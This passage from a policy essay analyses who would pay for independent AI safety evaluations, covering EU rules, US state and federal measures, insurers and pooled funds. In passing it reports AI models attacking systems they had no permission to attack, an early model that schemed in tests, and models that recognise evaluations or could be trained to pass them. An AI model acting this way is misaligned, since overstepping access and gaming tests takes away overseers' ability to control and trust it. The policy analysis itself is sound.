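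OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face breach. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in systems they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

Evidence of this kind is valuable but unreliable. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, and the company found it only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face breach. A client that pays for a test of hacking skill may have no reason to search the transcripts for anything else. Cyber tests are also unlikely to reveal much about how fast AI is accelerating research, or about a goal that a model conceals during ordinary office work. Such evidence may also become rarer. OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers handle isolation and internet access, and safer test environments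 will give agents fewer chances to act outside them.

### Risks outside the two categories

Dividing AI risks into misuse and loss of control leaves out many harms that involve neither a malicious user nor a model acting outside human control. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* drew on 186 reports that developers released with their models, 248 third-party evaluations, and interviews with developers. It looked for tests of bias, fairness and privacy, and for information about environmental impact and the workers who helped produce the models.

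Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and performance differences between groups more broadly and rigorously. They can study much of this by prompting a released model, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, how much the model cost to build, or what work its content moderators did. The interviews showed that developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

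Commercial incentives also explain some of these gaps. A customer may care whether a model is biased against the customer's users, but has less reason to ask what content moderators are paid or how much water a data centre uses. More money for outside testers would help them test for bias, but it wouldn't reveal facts that only the developer knows.

Donors who care mainly about catastrophes may not fill the gap either. The European Commission has set aside part of its testing budget for discrimination and other social risks, though less than it planned to spend on loss of control. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports its own tests of how the model treats users under 18 and people in mental distress, but it names no outside evaluator for either. These harms affect people who use the product every day, and a developer could have commercial and ethical reasons to prevent them. But the harms could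 still go without independent testing even if every misuse and loss-of-control evaluation had secure funding.

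## Whether laws, insurers or shared funds could create buyers

A developer that gains too little from a loss-of-control evaluation to buy one voluntarily might still pay for it if a law or an insurer required it, or if other developers shared the cost. But none of these would help much if the developer could meet the requirement with the misuse tests it already buys.

### The EU's duty to use outside evaluators

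The EU has the most specific duty. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception and models that create or improve other AI systems among the possible causes, so the term covers scheming and automated AI research as well as autonomy.

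Signatories to the Code must have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer therefore can't meet its duty on loss of control by ordering more jailbreak tests. It must also give evaluators suitable access, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

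Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no difference in the model's propensities or safeguards that would make it riskier. This should exempt small, cheap models but not new frontier models. The exception works less well for scheming than for hacking skill, because a developer that hasn't looked for a change in propensity won't know of one.

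The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations test for loss of control, so developers could plausibly use this exception at first. But the shortage needn't last, because the duty may require few evaluators. The experts who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If 15 companies each released two new frontier models a year, and each evaluation took five people 20 working days, the evaluations would take 3,000 person-days, or a year's work for about 14 full-time staff. This also suggests that the duty would support only a small industry.

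The developer chooses the evaluator, but the provisions on outside evaluation don't mention a fee. METR could do a required test at its donors' expense, and the developer would still comply. The law would then have increased demand for testing without adding a paying client.

Evaluators that do charge may not count as independent under the Code, which requires them to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A single fee probably doesn't amount to dependence, but a tester that earns most of its income from one company might not qualify. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. How the office scores financial independence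 could determine whether a company like Apollo can build a business on this duty.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A fine that large could persuade a developer to pay for an evaluation. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $300 million. If skipping a $1 million evaluation carried a 1% chance of that fine, the expected penalty would be $3 million, three times the cost of the evaluation.

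The chance of a fine depends on whether officials would notice a missing or weak test. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He also notes that companies can comply without signing the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed might argue that its internal tests are enough. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

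The Code also leaves a gap for models that developers use only internally. It requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house might run only lighter checks, even though some of the worst loss-of-control risks could arise during internal use.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, don't create a buyer for outside testing. Neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both states, but neither final law included one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties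 to assess catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how much outside testing to buy.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a review of the developer's compliance with the law and of its internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, has the developer choose and pay the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

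That text counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the auditor doesn't have to test any model, only to check whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer with a vague framework would have much less to prove than one that had promised a thorough scheming evaluation.

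The audit requirement would mainly create work for compliance specialists, though they might hire METR or Apollo for technical advice. The senate's text caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a serious audit cost $5 million, paying the fine would be cheaper, although few companies would want the state's attorney general to sue them for skipping it.

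### The White House accord and three bills in Congress

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. President Trump and the companies signed the underlying accord in September. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

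The accord could produce six paying clients within weeks, but it isn't clear what they will be buying. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the "key areas" the companies' new internal controls must monitor remain undefined. If the companies choose their own auditors, they will probably pick firms they already know, and an auditor that examined only misuse safeguards might satisfy the accord.

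*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal (not law) | Who would test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
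| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, with tests before internal or public use |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could create a large market for outside testers. The regulator's instructions to the verification organisations would determine whether that market included loss-of-control evaluation. If developers chose and paid those organisations, the market could end up much like today's, with more customers.

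Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the testing itself, presumably at taxpayers' expense. The bill would also let CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight. CAISI would have to measure the pace of progress to enforce a limit on it, which would give the government a reason to pay for research-acceleration studies like METR's at Anthropic. These studies have no obvious commercial buyer.

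Evaluators inside a company could also examine how it trains its models. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Apollo doubts developers would buy these assessments to help with debugging. A company's own engineers are better placed to investigate the failures that bother them, and outsiders are most useful for finding failures the company has little reason to look for.

Hashim considers delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The bill has one Republican backer, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three.

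### Insurers, customers and investors

Private companies could also demand tests. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote outside audits of frontier AI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports Brundage's argument that insurers, business customers and investors may come to require these audits. For example, an insurer selling business-interruption cover could require an audit of the AI models a company relies on. Insurers could also require audits before they cover AI developers. The insured company would normally pay for the audit, and the insurer could decide which auditors to accept.

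The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, writes its own standards and has donated to AVERI. Brundage says the company sees audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. Neither Kahn's article nor Brundage's launch announcement, *The Launch of AVERI*, mentions an insurance standard that requires a loss-of-control evaluation.

An insurer would have good reason to require tests for ordinary agent failures, such as deleting a customer's files, because it would pay the claims. In a catastrophe, though, it would pay no more than the policy limit. Suppose that limit is $500 million and a disaster would cost the world $100 billion. An evaluation that cut the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an average of $100 million in losses but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have little reason to require one that cost $1 million. Insurance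 moves some of the developer's losses to another company, but it doesn't by itself make either company pay for the public's losses.

Governments could change that by making developers liable for more of the harm and requiring them to insure against it. With a policy limit of $10 billion, the same evaluation would save the insurer $10 million, but it is uncertain whether any insurer would sell such a large policy. Koivula and Tlaie argue that discounts for tested companies will need strong liability laws to support them, because AI risks are more global and interconnected than car accidents. *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding paper, recommends that governments resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies and require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

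Large customers could write audit requirements into their contracts. The developer would then probably pay for the audits and recover the cost through its prices. A business mostly wants to know that the model will work as promised. Governments may have broader concerns when they buy AI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends especially strong audit requirements for health and defence. A defence ministry would have an obvious reason to ask whether an agent might conceal its actions.

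Investors have more at stake than most customers, because a serious incident could wipe out their investment. Brundage adds that a publicly traded AI company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the US securities regulator if an AI failure lowered its share price. Investors might therefore care how a company monitors its own agents. But they can't lose more than they put in, so they also have too little reason to pay for preventing harm to everyone else.

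### A fund that picks the testers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies paying $30 million each would raise $150 million a year, ten times what METR wanted for 2026.

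An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, approve evaluation methods and rotate assessors so none became too close to any one company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

A pooled fund directly addresses the public-good problem, because developers would share the cost of tests and methods that benefit all of them. It could pay for research on evaluation awareness or for a comparison of several companies' internal agents. But the proposal reserves no money for loss-of-control evaluation. One suggested qualification for assessors is a track record in red teaming, which could favour firms that test for jailbreaks. The existing AI Safety Fund, to which four developers contributed, gave only one of its 11 listed grants to a project on scheming.

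The fund's independence could also be hard to maintain. Under the proposal, the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. The proposal's model for independent administration is the AI Safety Fund under the Meridian Institute, but the Forum has since taken over that fund. Unless a law required contributions to the new fund, a company could also stop contributing after an unwelcome finding.

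Brundage has suggested pooled funding too, along with a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, a regulator or another independent body could assign an auditor to each developer and bill the developer. The auditor would have less reason to please the developer, who couldn't replace it with a more lenient one. The assigning body would also have to set or review the fees, or developers could keep the audits superficial by paying too little.

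### AVERI's assurance levels and first audit

AVERI itself depends on donors. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if audits became common, but no donor provides most of its money. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts free model credits and, unlike METR, takes donations from the companies' other employees.

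*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first matches the best current practice, in which outsiders test particular systems and rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third level or at the fourth, which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

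The levels measure confidence rather than coverage, so a company could get a high rating for an audit of only its defences against misuse. The paper recommends that audits as a whole cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. Loss of control belongs under unintended behaviour, but that category also includes ordinary errors, and an auditor could spend most of its time on those.

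AVERI's first audit shows how far practice is from the higher levels. According to MINT Lab, AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a "double-blind" pilot in the summer of 2026. The test ran in a secure enclave, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing. Google and AVERI approved the code in advance, then Google supplied the model and AVERI supplied the questions, both encrypted. Google couldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train its models on them, and AVERI couldn't copy the model. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score.

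Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work, so the audit isn't evidence that anyone will pay for one. Its questions came from a set that tests for harmful content, so it wasn't a loss-of-control evaluation either. The model was small enough to fit on a single processor, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The main expense was staff time spent on legal agreements and code review. The method could still be useful for loss-of-control tests because it would let an evaluator use private tasks without giving them to the developer, but it wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test.

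### Whether required tests would be any good

A company that has to buy a test it doesn't want may look for the cheapest one that satisfies the rule. Brundage worries that auditors will turn out huge numbers of low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Koivula and Tlaie point to a failure in financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud.

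This danger is greater for loss-of-control evaluation than for jailbreak testing. If a jailbreak tester does a poor job, the public may jailbreak the model within days of its release. But a test for scheming that finds nothing looks much the same whether the model is safe, the test was weak or the model detected that it was being tested, so a developer could buy weak tests for years before anyone noticed.

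The mechanisms differ in how they would keep tests from becoming too weak, and in what would happen after a bad result:

| Mechanism | Protection against weak tests | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Qualified evaluators, state-of-the-art methods and official oversight | The developer may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can intervene |
| Illinois law | Competent auditors whose fees don't depend on the result | A published report, and fines for some violations |
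| White House accord | Standards for internal controls, due in January | No penalty |
| SAFE AI Act (not law) | The government tests models itself | The government can block release |
| Insurance | The insurer loses money if it relies on poor tests | Higher premiums or no cover |
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund chooses the assessors | None directly |

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an official body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that the United States created to supervise accounting firms after Enron and other scandals. Such a body could reject an evaluation for scheming that used too few scenarios or ignored signs of evaluation awareness. But it would need experts who understand the tests, and AI companies already compete to hire them.

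Lawmakers could instead list the exact tests that developers must pass. That would make it harder to cheat on quality, but the list would soon be out of date. METR's time-horizon measure, for example, went from usable to unreliable in seven months. The EU's approach, which asks for qualified people, enough time and open-ended testing, is better suited to a field that changes this quickly. But it lets a developer and a regulator argue for months about what counts as state of the art.

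### Whether tests matter without rules behind them

An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A sceptic could therefore argue that finding buyers is the wrong goal, and that more testing will achieve little until governments can stop a dangerous model.

Voluntary testing has had some effect. Anthropic raised its risk estimate after the cyber incidents. It also released a version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed less in some tests than the early version Apollo had advised against deploying, though Apollo's advice may not have caused the improvement, since Anthropic might have kept training the model anyway. Published findings can also inform lawmakers, who would otherwise have to rely on what developers tell them.

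These examples are weaker evidence about cases where acting on a finding would be very expensive. A company may fix a problem that takes two weeks and still refuse to cancel a model that cost billions. Under the EU Code, a signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the signatory writes the criteria and is the first to judge whether they are met. The Commission can intervene, but only if its small staff finds the problem.

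Attaching automatic consequences to loss-of-control tests is also difficult in practice. There is still no agreed scheming rate above which a model is considered dangerous. If a law set the limit at 1%, a developer could pass by training its model to recognise the test scenarios. Lawmakers need better tests before they can set sensible limits, which is a reason to pay for evaluation research before such rules exist.

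Some consequences don't require a numerical limit. A regulator could order further testing after a worrying result, or make the company explain publicly why it went ahead. Another option is liability, which the SAFE AI Act would impose on developers for unintended actions their models take against third parties, regardless of test scores. In the earlier worked example, the developer would have bought the evaluation if it had borne 1% of the harm instead of 0.5%. Liability could raise its share to that level, although a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers can pay.

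A developer has much more to gain from finding a lenient evaluator when a bad result can block a product worth billions than when the result is only reported in a system card. A law that lets regulators stop a release but lets developers pick their own testers could therefore make the tests less reliable. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government evaluators. Requiring developers to pay for private evaluators they don't choose could also avoid it.
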